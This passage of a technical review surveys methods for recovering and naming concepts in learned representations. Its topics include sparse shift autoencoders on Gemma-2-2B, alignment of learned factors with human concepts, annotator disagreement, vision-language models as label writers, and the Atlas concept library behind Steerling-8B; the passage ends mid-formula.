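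Filtering requires someone to choose the concepts in advance. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* instead uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. One pair describes a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". The two descriptions differ in judgement, colour and texture but share the same shape and object.

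The method assumes that a language model encodes concepts linearly. If c lists the values of all the concepts in a text, the activation vector is h = Ac for some unknown matrix A. A language model may encode far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and then no one can work back from h to c. Subtracting the activations of the two texts makes the problem smaller:

δ = h′ − h = A(c′ − c)

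Any concept that stays the same across a pair drops out of the comparison. The learner therefore only has to recover the concepts that vary in at least some pairs, and there can be fewer of these than there are dimensions.

A sparse shift autoencoder has an encoder r, which turns the difference δ into a list of concept changes, and a decoder q, which rebuilds δ from that list. Both are linear apart from a constant. Training solves

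minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

where E is the average over pairs and ‖r(δ)‖₀ is the number of non-zero changes. The constraint makes the model explain each pair with few changes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder also favours few active factors, but it applies this preference to the activations themselves, where no such guarantee of recovery holds. Because a count has no useful slope for training, the researchers use the sum of the absolute changes in practice.

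Limiting the number of changes excludes rotated factors, as it does for the pairs of objects that differ in one factor. If every pair of texts changes either sentiment or topic but not both, setting β = 1 rules out 45-degree mixtures of the two, because these would need two changes per pair.

The theorem generalises this argument. Without the constraint, the learner recovers the varying concepts only up to a linear mixture, but with β set to the true average number of changes, it recovers them up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector, which changes one concept when added to an activation. If the concepts were still mixed, adding a column could change all of them.

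### Concepts that always change together

For each varying concept, the theorem requires that every other varying concept change in at least one pair where the first stays the same. Many concepts can still change in the same pair. If sentiment, topic and tone vary, for example, it is enough to have some pairs that change sentiment and topic, some that change sentiment and tone, and some that change topic and tone.

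But suppose every positive text about sport comes with a negative text about politics, so that sentiment and topic always change together. If the sizes of the two changes vary independently, the true description and the rotated one both have two changes per pair and satisfy β = 2, so the learner cannot separate sentiment from topic. If the sizes are always proportional, all the differences lie on one line and the learner finds a single direction for "positive and about sport". More pairs of the same kind would not help. Rajendran and colleagues' second condition rules out the same problem in filtered data. If all red objects are large and all large objects are red, no method can tell the two concepts apart.

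The theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, but for many language concepts they do not. A word is in English or in French, so its language changes by a fixed amount. Suppose a third of the pairs change only gender, a third only language and a third both, always by one unit. With the true directions, describing one pair of each kind takes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 changes. With one direction for gender and another for "gender and language together", it takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so counting changes does not favour either model. The sum of absolute changes can distinguish them. If the true directions are perpendicular and every direction has length 1, the sum is 4 for the true model and 4.83 for the other.

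### What the pairs recovered

One of the paper's data sets has exactly this mix of gender and language changes. The researchers used it and seven others to train sparse shift autoencoders on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Four of the data sets each consisted of roughly 100 to 200 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". For comparison, the researchers tested GemmaScope, a large pre-trained sparse autoencoder, and linear probes, which are linear predictors trained on concept labels. The table shows the MCC between learned factors and concept labels.

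| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words, gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, English to French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
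| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The first two sets of words and TruthfulQA each vary a single concept, so their scores show whether some learned factor follows the concept, but not whether the method can separate two concepts. The word pairs with French and German are a better test of this, and on them the sparse shift autoencoder had a large advantage over GemmaScope. The advantage almost disappeared with Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, where the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.71 and a pre-trained sparse autoencoder 0.70. On the four sets of longer texts, probes with access to labels did better than the sparse shift autoencoder, usually by a wide margin. The score for biographies varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

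To test steering, the team compared each learned vector with the difference between two texts that differ in one concept. Methods with a higher MCC generally produced vectors closer to this difference. A vector for "English to French" learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects, whereas vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

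In another test, an autoencoder with exactly as many factors as varying concepts had an MCC of 0.99 on the word pairs. With more factors, MCC fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, but steering became more accurate. The researchers could not tell whether the extra factors had mixed the concepts. In practice nobody knows the right number of factors, and in their main experiments the researchers used as many as the activations have dimensions.

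The researchers added the gender vector while Gemma continued sentences about jobs that people associate with men. For a sentence about the head of a technology start-up, none of the three continuations without the vector contained a gendered word. With the vector at strength 1, all three mainly used female words. GemmaScope's vector needed a higher strength to produce a similar shift. However, the researchers found the gender vector by choosing the decoder column that correlated best with gender labels. Someone without labels would have to try each column and judge from the output what it changed.

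The researchers suggest that users could form pairs by drawing two texts at random. But two random texts can differ in almost any concept, so nearly every concept would vary somewhere in the data. If the number of varying concepts exceeded the number of dimensions in the activations, the theorem would no longer apply. Someone therefore has to construct pairs that hold most of the model's concepts fixed.

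### Predicting combinations that the data do not contain

Filtered collections, factories and interventions all change the distribution of some concepts while the mixing function stays the same. *Concept Modulation Models* describes such data with one chain:

attribute → modulator → concept → observation

The attribute identifies the condition, for example the factory that made an object or the drug a cell received. It determines a modulator, such as the variance in size of the objects that factory makes. The modulator sets the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts produce the observation. Any two conditions differ only in their modulators.

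The central quantity is the attribute potential, which compares the distribution of the concepts c under attribute a with that under a reference attribute a₀:

Δ_a(c) = log p(c|a) − log p(c|a₀)

This is the same log ratio that appeared for the factories, the lamps and the filters. The paper proves that, under conditions that keep the mixing reversible, if two models agree on all the observed attributes, then an invertible map τ relates their concepts, with Δ′_a(c) = Δ_a(τ(c)) for every observed a. Identifiability then depends on which maps satisfy these equations. The framework covers nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables, the identifiable VAE, several interventional methods and models of how drugs or genetic changes affect cells, but each kind of model still needs its own proof to rule out harmful maps.

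The framework also describes what a learner can recover when the attributes vary too little. Suppose objects differ in size, brightness and hue, and the attributes multiply the density of the concepts c by exp(λ·c), where λ is the modulator. If only the size and brightness entries of λ change, the potentials don't depend on hue. The learner can then recover size and brightness up to a linear mixture and a shift, but its third factor can be almost anything.

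The paper's second question is whether models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on new ones. In general they may not, because a flexible model could treat an unseen attribute in any way and still fit the data equally well. Agreement requires an assumption that connects the new condition to the old ones.

Interventions on different factors provide such a connection. Suppose an engineer raises the variance of the lamps' size and also stops size from affecting brightness. Each factor's equation changes as it did when that factor was changed alone, so the log ratio for the double intervention is the sum of the log ratios for the two single ones. Any two models of this kind that fit the ordinary lamps and both single interventions must therefore agree on the images from the double intervention, even if no one has seen those images.

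The same reasoning extends to larger sets of conditions. Suppose a laboratory has ten drugs, and each drug and each pair of drugs adds its own term to the log-density of the concepts, but larger groups add nothing more. Data from 56 conditions (untreated cells, the ten single drugs and the 45 pairs) then determine the distribution of the concepts for all 1,024 possible combinations. If three drugs together had an effect that none of the pairs showed, the prediction could be wrong, and data from the 56 conditions would not reveal the error.

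These results apply to models that fit exactly, and the paper does not test the results on data. They also require every condition to allow the same range of concept values. The current framework does not cover interventions that fix a factor at a single value, like those that Ahuja and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use, because the log ratio is then undefined.

A learner can predict new combinations without having separated the concepts. Suppose one drug raises the average of a cell's first property by 2, another raises that of the second property by 2, and their effects add up. In the factors rotated by 45 degrees, the two shifts are (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), which add up to (2.83, 0). Converting this back to the original properties gives an increase of 2 in each, the same as the unrotated model predicts. Accurate predictions for unseen combinations are therefore no evidence that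 the learned factors match the properties a biologist would name.

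## Matching recovered factors to people's concepts

Suppose a method has recovered five factors of the lamps exactly, up to order and scale. The user has five columns of numbers but doesn't know which column is size or whether a high value means a large lamp. To name the factors, the user needs an alignment map, a function that matches learned factors to named human concepts. Such a map may not exist if the user thinks in terms other than the five factors.

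### Interpretability depends on the observer

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines interpretability relative to a particular person. In its model, a machine and a person observe the same image. The machine turns the image into learned factors, and the person turns it into concepts that depend on their expertise and purpose. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, while a patient would find it meaningless.

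The person's concepts can also differ from the factors that produced the image. A colour-blind observer can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that shaped it. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. "Redness" is easy to understand, but Marconato and colleagues argue that redness does not cause the apple's appearance.

To explain how names reach the learned factors, they imagine giving the person a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the factors. The person turns the "size" knob and watches. If one reading moves in a way they can anticipate, they can call it "size". A set of learned factors is aligned if each factor mⱼ has the form

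mⱼ = μⱼ(h_π(j), noise)

where h_π(j) is the one human concept that goes with factor j. Turning the other knobs must leave mⱼ unchanged while that concept is fixed. The function μⱼ must also be monotonic on average, meaning that it always rises or always falls as the concept increases. Every concept needs at least one factor, but two factors can share a concept, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

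A user can understand a model's explanation even if their concepts don't align perfectly with the model's. For a user to understand why a model calls an apple ripe, "red" has to mean the same thing to the model and the user, but "blue" does not. Even when the concepts in an explanation are aligned, an overloaded or inattentive user can misunderstand it.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, also define interpretability for a given user. They treat a concept as a set of descriptions together with the objects that fit them, so "noir" is a sound translation of "black", which describes the same objects. They further require that the user can predict the model's outputs and reason about models of its kind. A model with perfectly aligned concepts would therefore still not be interpretable if its task layer were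 too complicated for that user.

### Why separating the factors is not enough

Marconato and colleagues prove that the one-concept condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Monotonicity is an extra requirement. The table shows four learned factors that depend on size alone, so all four are perfectly disentangled.

| True size | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (−z₁) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
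| Cubed (z₁³) | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Squared (z₁²) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Shuffled | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The reversed factor is aligned because it always falls as size increases, but a user who assumes that higher means larger will misjudge every lamp that isn't average. The cubed factor keeps the lamps in order but distorts the distances between them, making the step from 1 to 2 seven times as long as the step from 0 to 1. The squared factor is not aligned, since it gives the largest and smallest lamps the same value. The shuffled factor loses no information, but nobody could guess from a few examples what value it would give a new size.

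Some of these failures are more likely than others. Time-contrastive learning can return the factors' squares when only their variances change. Categories such as "cube", "ball" and "cylinder", which have no natural order, can easily be shuffled. A continuous factor can't be shuffled if a theorem guarantees its recovery up to a continuous one-to-one function, because such a function of a single number either always rises or always falls.

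Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately. To test the first, one intervenes on the other concepts and checks how much the factor changes. To test the second, one uses a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in its factor. They know of no suitable measure for human concepts that influence one another.

### Finding the match with a few labels

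Turning a knob means changing the object, which is often impossible. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a small set of concept labels instead. They begin with any method that recovers the factors up to order and a separate function of each. Someone then labels the concepts in n examples, and the algorithm predicts each concept C from all d learned factors at once. It minimises

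(1/n)‖C − Σⱼ φ(mⱼ)βʲ‖² + λ√p Σⱼ‖βʲ‖

The function φ turns each factor into p numbers. With p = 1, φ can return the factor unchanged, while a larger p allows curved relationships. The vector βʲ holds the p coefficients for factor j, and ‖βʲ‖ is its length. This regression is called the group lasso, and its penalty tends to set all of a factor's coefficients to zero together.

The effect is easiest to see when p = 1 and the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1. The penalty then moves each ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that in absolute value. With λ = 0.4, coefficients of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.15 become 0.7, 0 and 0, so only the first factor remains.

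Choosing the largest coefficient for each concept could assign the same factor to two concepts. Suppose the coefficients on two factors are 0.9 and 0.7 for size, and 0.8 and 0.1 for brightness. Both concepts have their largest coefficient on the first factor. The algorithm therefore chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total. Giving the first factor to size yields 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and giving it to brightness yields 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, so the algorithm matches the first factor to brightness and the second to size.

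The main theorem assumes that each concept depends on one factor through φ, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let

λ₀ = (2σ/√n) √(1 + √(8 log(d/δ)/p) + 8 log(d/δ)/p)

and set λ = 4λ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ/d, the error in every βʲ for a given concept is then at most cλ√p. If the true coefficient vector is longer than twice this bound, its estimate must be longer than the bound and all the others must be shorter, so the algorithm finds the right factor. When this holds for every concept, the whole matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

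The constant c is 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), where a measures how weakly the factors correlate. For p = 1, a must be greater than 1 and no correlation between two factors may exceed 1/(14a), so all correlations must be below 0.071. In the chain where larger lamps hold stronger bulbs, size and brightness have a correlation of 0.71, ten times the limit. The limit also applies to correlations within the labelled sample. In a sample of 100, two independent factors typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1, so even independent factors would often exceed the limit.

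### The bound and the experiments

With five factors, unit noise, 1,000 labels, p = 1 and δ = 0.05, log(d/δ) is 4.61, λ₀ is 0.42 and λ is 1.68. If the factors are uncorrelated, c = 1 and the error bound is 1.68, so the theorem guarantees a match only for coefficients above 3.35. A factor with a coefficient that large would account for at least 92% of the variance in its concept's labels. If correlations can be as high as 0.036, then a = 2, c = 4.43 and the coefficient must exceed 14.8.

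For a coefficient of 1, where half the variance in the labels is noise, the theorem requires about 11,200 labels in the uncorrelated case and 220,000 when a = 2. Far fewer were enough in the experiments. The table shows the share of wrongly matched factors for the version with p = 1, averaged over 50 runs. The last column gives the average R² between each concept and its matched factor. The time series were simulated with ten factors, and the images showed 3D objects. DMS-VAE and CITRIS-VAE are designed for data that change over time.

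| Data and method | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | R² with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Time series, identifiable VAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Images, identifiable VAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

In three of the four cases, 100 labels gave an almost perfect matching. The theorem's guarantee is therefore conservative and a poor guide to how many labels to collect. The method also worked on simulated factors with correlations well above the limit.

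A factor can be matched to the right concept and still capture it poorly. With 10,000 labels, the identifiable VAE's factors for the time series were all matched correctly, yet on average they explained only 28% of their concepts' variance. Matching with a small neural network often gave a higher R², for instance 0.65 instead of 0.44 for CITRIS-VAE, but took about 100 times as much computing time. Fokkema and colleagues also offer a version that allows almost any function between a factor and its concept. It finds the right matching as the number of labels grows, but has no error bound for a given number of labels.

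The "concepts" in these experiments were the simulators' own factors, and a program supplied the labels. The results show that a few exact labels can put factors in the right order, but the experiments didn't test whether the factors match people's concepts.

### Are causal factors the concepts people want?

Rajendran and colleagues see no obvious reason why the true causes of an image should be concepts that people understand. People also keep inventing concepts. Nobody had the concept of a mobile phone a hundred years ago, for example. A fixed list of causal factors would not include concepts invented later, which is one reason their method recovers only the concepts that someone chooses to filter for.

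*Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) proposes building concepts out of learned factors, because useful human concepts are often entangled or cause one another, so independent factors can't simply serve as concepts. The model learns the factors first and then learns, for each task, how concepts depend on them. For example, if a model has already learned size and brightness, a shop that starts to sell "premium" lamps needs labels only to teach the model which combinations count as premium. This doesn't help if the new concept depends on something that never varied in the training data.

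Marconato and colleagues also argue that causes matter because people's concepts include causal expectations. Anyone who knows that heating metal changes its colour would not accept the name "temperature" for a factor that had no effect on colour. If the factors are aligned, heating the metal changes the learned temperature and the learned colour together. But the model may also have its own causal graph, which someone could use to predict the effects of heating. If that graph has no arrow from temperature to colour, the prediction will be wrong even though both factors have the right names.

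Which side is right depends on what the user wants to do. "Premium" is a good concept for sorting photographs of lamps but a bad one for planning a change. A manufacturer could make a lamp more premium with a larger body or a stronger bulb, which would affect its weight and heat differently. Rajendran and colleagues partly concede this. Their concepts can be causal variables, but it isn't possible to determine which ones cause which from the filtered data they use.

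### When annotators disagree

Any alignment map also depends on whose labels it uses. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half US politicians. Each person answered 36 such questions about one target twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers, allowing for this inconsistency. The researchers estimate that common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings. People also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

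Marti and colleagues report an average reliability of 50% between people, which they interpret as an even chance that two people agree. It is hard to know what to make of this figure, since two people answering by coin toss would also agree half the time. The groups are better evidence of stable differences. There is also more room for opinion in judging how similar two animals are than in judging whether a wing is black.

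Even the labels for birds are not fully reliable. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph with the species-wide labels that Koh and colleagues derived from them. The two sets agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when workers had marked their labels as definite.

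The audit gives three reasons. A bird's legs or tail may be hidden in a photograph. The vote also erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. And workers make mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when the photograph shows only its head. Each photograph had one worker, so the 82% doesn't measure how often two people would disagree about the same picture.

A model that labeled only what each photograph shows would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks matched them about 97% of the time, so they must have predicted some concepts from what is typical of the species. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a model that had to compute each concept from a small patch of the image. When trained on species labels, it often used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail.

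*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) let annotators express doubt by dividing probability among the possible answers. The annotators gave substantial probability to attributes that researchers usually remove from the data set for being too rare. Many assigned too much probability in total, so their numbers can't be treated as exact probabilities. How a model handled uncertainty greatly affected concept correction at test time but had little effect during training.

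In Fokkema and colleagues' method, random labeling mistakes raise σ, and doubling σ quadruples the number of labels needed. Disagreement about what a label means is a more serious problem. Suppose half the annotators call a lamp "impressive" for its size and the other half for its brightness. In the pooled labels, size and brightness each get half the weight they have for the annotators who use them, so collecting more labels never produces a one-to-one match. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from its actual user. Asking only about poorly aligned concepts would save effort, but they don't know how to find these without a full set of labels.

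### When the list of concepts leaves something out

People can agree on every label and still lack a concept that the task requires. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who dives into the ocean can get closer to both poles at once, which the person can't explain without the concept of depth. The paper calls a hidden concept "frustrating" if it connects two known concepts in a way that contradicts their expected relationship.

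To detect frustration, they train three models on the activations of a large pre-trained network. A concept bottleneck gives a direction for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder gives directions found without labels. An ordinary classifier shows which directions matter for the task. The similarity of directions q and d is

qᵀFd/√(qᵀFq · dᵀFd)

where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over examples near the classifier's decision boundary. Here p is the predicted probability and g is the gradient of the classifier's score, which shows how small changes in the activations affect the answer.

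Two known concepts are frustrated if the sign of their similarity differs from the sign of the product of their similarities to some unlabelled direction. For example, if two concepts have a similarity of −0.2 to each other but similarities of 0.5 and 0.6 to the same unlabelled direction, they are frustrated because the product, 0.30, is positive. A pair's score is the largest absolute value among the products whose sign differs from that of the pair's similarity.

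In 50 simulations of the traveller's world, the score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one. An ordinary geometric similarity measure, which ignores the task, did not distinguish the two.

The team then generated 600 synthetic data sets. Concept bottlenecks were less accurate when the hidden concepts were frustrating than when they reinforced the known ones, while ordinary classifiers did about equally well in both cases. Frustration doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. Parisini and colleagues derive a formula for the best accuracy that the known concepts allow on these data. Suppose two known concepts have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, both push the answer towards "yes", and the hidden concept has a covariance of 0.25 with each. If the hidden concept also pushes towards "yes", the best accuracy can be 81%, compared with 75% when it is unrelated to the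 known concepts. If it pushes equally hard towards "no", accuracy falls to 65%, even though the contradiction between the concepts is the same as when it pushes towards "yes".

The frustration score was also higher for the synthetic data sets with frustrating concepts, but this result is difficult to explain. The best possible classifier for these data has a gradient that points in the same direction everywhere, so all similarities are 1 or −1, their signs never conflict, and its score is exactly zero. The differences in score must therefore come from how the trained classifiers differed from the best one.

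One test on real data covered sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment. The other test covered photographs of gulls and terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the hidden one. In both tasks, adding the hidden concept to the bottleneck reduced the frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488). This is weak evidence, because the comparison used ten cross-validation runs with overlapping training data. The researchers had also chosen concepts they already knew to be in conflict. Someone with a truly incomplete list of concepts would get only a high score and a direction whose meaning they would still have to work out.

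## Concept labels written by other models, and their use in language models

Even when people agree about a concept, labelling it takes a lot of work. Judging 112 concepts in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes 1.3 million decisions, and the training text of a language model contains billions of passages. Researchers have therefore begun using other models to write the labels. This removes most of the human work, but the learned factors reflect how the annotating model uses each concept, including its mistakes.

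### Vision-language models as annotators

A vision-language model learns from images and text, so a researcher can describe a concept in words and use the model to detect it. CLIP turns an image and a description into two vectors, and their similarity serves as a graded label. LLaVA answers a question such as "is the object red?" with yes or no. Grounding DINO draws a box around any region that fits the description. Researchers can then train a concept bottleneck on these labels in place of human ones.

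In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with reference labels, using the same list of concepts for every annotator. In the table, precision is the share of the annotator's answers that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of reference labels that the annotator reproduces. Both are averaged over concepts.

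| Annotator | 3D shapes (precision / recall) | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

A person would find the shapes easiest, since each picture shows one plainly coloured object. Debole and colleagues suspect that the annotators failed on them because computer-drawn scenes differ from their training images. The high scores for birds also call for caution, because the usual bird labels describe the species and may not match a particular photograph.

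Poor labels often did little harm to the final answer, so task accuracy alone would not have revealed them. One bottleneck trained on CLIP's similarities detected a red pill-shaped object among the 3D shapes with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Its disentanglement score was only 0.28, compared with 0.99 for a bottleneck trained on the reference labels.

The effect on leakage was less consistent. Debole and colleagues measured leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 by testing how well the model's values for the concepts least related to the task predicted the answer, compared with the true values of those concepts. On faces, leakage was 0.41 with human labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 with machine labels. On birds, it was 0.10 with human labels and at most 0.02 with machine labels.

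The paper also reports an average concept AUC of 0.31 for the CLIP-based model on the shapes, which would be worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports 0.72 for this kind of model on the same data, so the earlier figures probably use a different scale.

Graded concepts are also difficult to label. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) made copies of one handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether three vision-language models could order them. CLIP scored each copy against the word "red". Moondream2 and Qwen2 compared two copies side by side and chose the redder one by majority vote over three attempts. All three models made many errors and mostly disagreed with one another. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes gave a different answer when the two pictures were swapped.

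Moondream2's image encoding nevertheless contained the information needed to rank the images by redness. Barbiero and colleagues made a set of example images ordered by redness and matched each test image to the example with the nearest encoding. This ranked the test images perfectly without retraining, so the errors arose when the model turned its encoding into an answer. The test covers only one digit and one colour, and it relied on examples made by someone who already knew their correct order.

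All these annotators are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are a better guide to the labels in existing concept models than to the labels the strongest current models could write.

### Adding a few hundred human annotations

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, try to avoid most of the human labelling by asking people to annotate only a few hundred images. They start from the idea that a vision-language model may place similar images close together in its internal space even if it answers questions about single images badly.

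They fit a Gaussian process for each concept in that space. This is a statistical model that predicts a value at a new point from labelled points nearby and also estimates its own uncertainty. The influence of a labelled image z on a new image z′ depends on their distance:

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ρ²))

The scale α and the length ρ come from the data. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is 1%. If no annotated image lies near a new one, the prediction is uncertain, and the method can select the most uncertain concepts for a person to label.

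The researchers began with 40 annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table shows the average F1 score for the concepts. The skin images show seven types of lesion. The Gaussian process here uses CLIP's internal space.

| Data (share of images annotated) | Best model with machine labels | Ordinary bottleneck, same share | Gaussian process | Ordinary bottleneck, all images |
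|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes (0.71%) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces (1.4%) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions (4.8%) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds (7.0%) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The probabilities were also more trustworthy. Their calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and how often the concept is present, was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models with machine labels.

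This method mostly replaces the machine's labels rather than repairing them. The Gaussian process learns only from the human annotations and uses the vision-language model only for its arrangement of the images. It worked about as well with DINO, a vision model that Debole and colleagues used without any text. With DINO, a simple linear predictor trained on the same few annotations matched or beat the Gaussian process on faces and skin lesions, so much of the benefit comes from a good image encoding.

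### How Atlas labels more than a trillion tokens

The most ambitious use of machine-written labels for text is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues, who made it, have a commercial interest in the results because they work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models and serves Steerling-8B to users. Julius Adebayo, who supervised the project, is the company's co-founder and chief executive, and his *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) presents models of this kind as the company's main purpose.

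No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so the team built one with a pipeline called Atlas. It has three stages.

In the first stage, the team split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Mistral-Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags describing features such as topic, purpose and tone. For instance, a passage about an episode of the *Pokémon* series received "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques". The model produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

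The second stage turned tags into concepts. A text-embedding model converted each distinct tag into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, should end up together. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each group was, and the team discarded about 17,000 groups. Mistral-Small then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The team then added short fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment, bringing the final library to 33,732 entries.

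In the third stage, the team applied the library by training a smaller annotator on 2.3 million chunks and running it over 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Label quality fell at this step. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, where 2 means at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the annotator's predictions averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's predictions.

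### What a label means when a model wrote it

In Atlas, a single model, Mistral-Small, writes the tags, names the groups and decides which groups make sense. A "known concept" is therefore a pattern in Mistral-Small's tagging, as reproduced by the annotator. If Mistral-Small regularly tagged sarcasm as anger, the groups, names and final labels would all repeat the mistake, and a judge that made the same mistake would approve them. With several human annotators, comparing their answers shows where they disagree, but a single annotating model gives only one answer per chunk, so this check isn't possible.

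Madsen and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ran a study with people. For each concept they listed the words most typical of its chunks, measured by

lift(w, c) = P(w|c)/P(w)

where P(w|c) is the frequency of word w in chunks with concept c, and P(w) is its frequency overall. If "ballot" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks about elections and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

In the first phase, which covered 100 concepts, nine annotators saw only these lists. They named each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They judged the list recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%. In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from.

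| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

People can therefore recognise many of the concepts, and Mistral-Small names them well, although it had the advantage of working from 50 to 100 tags while people had only the word lists. More importantly, the study tests names against word lists, and a name can fit its list even if the annotator labelled the wrong passages. People directly checked the relevance of tags and concepts only for samples of 50 chunks.

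### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. In training, some of the tokens in a text are hidden and the model has to restore them. For each position, the main network computes a vector h, and an ordinary model would convert h directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ is the predicted probability of labelled concept i and Kᵢ is a vector learned for that concept. The unknown part û has the same form but uses about 101,000 concepts without labels. The remainder ε is what the other two parts don't capture.

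The score for token y is the dot product of h with a vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Each labelled concept adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the score of token y. For example, if the concept "elections" has a probability of 0.8 and Kᵢ·W_y is 1.5 for the token "ballot", the concept adds 1.2 to that token's score.

The exactness of this split is a matter of arithmetic. Because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts add up to h whatever the concept vectors are, and the sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large remainder would make the split practically empty. They therefore rely on training to give the parts their intended roles, with the loss

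L = L_text + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

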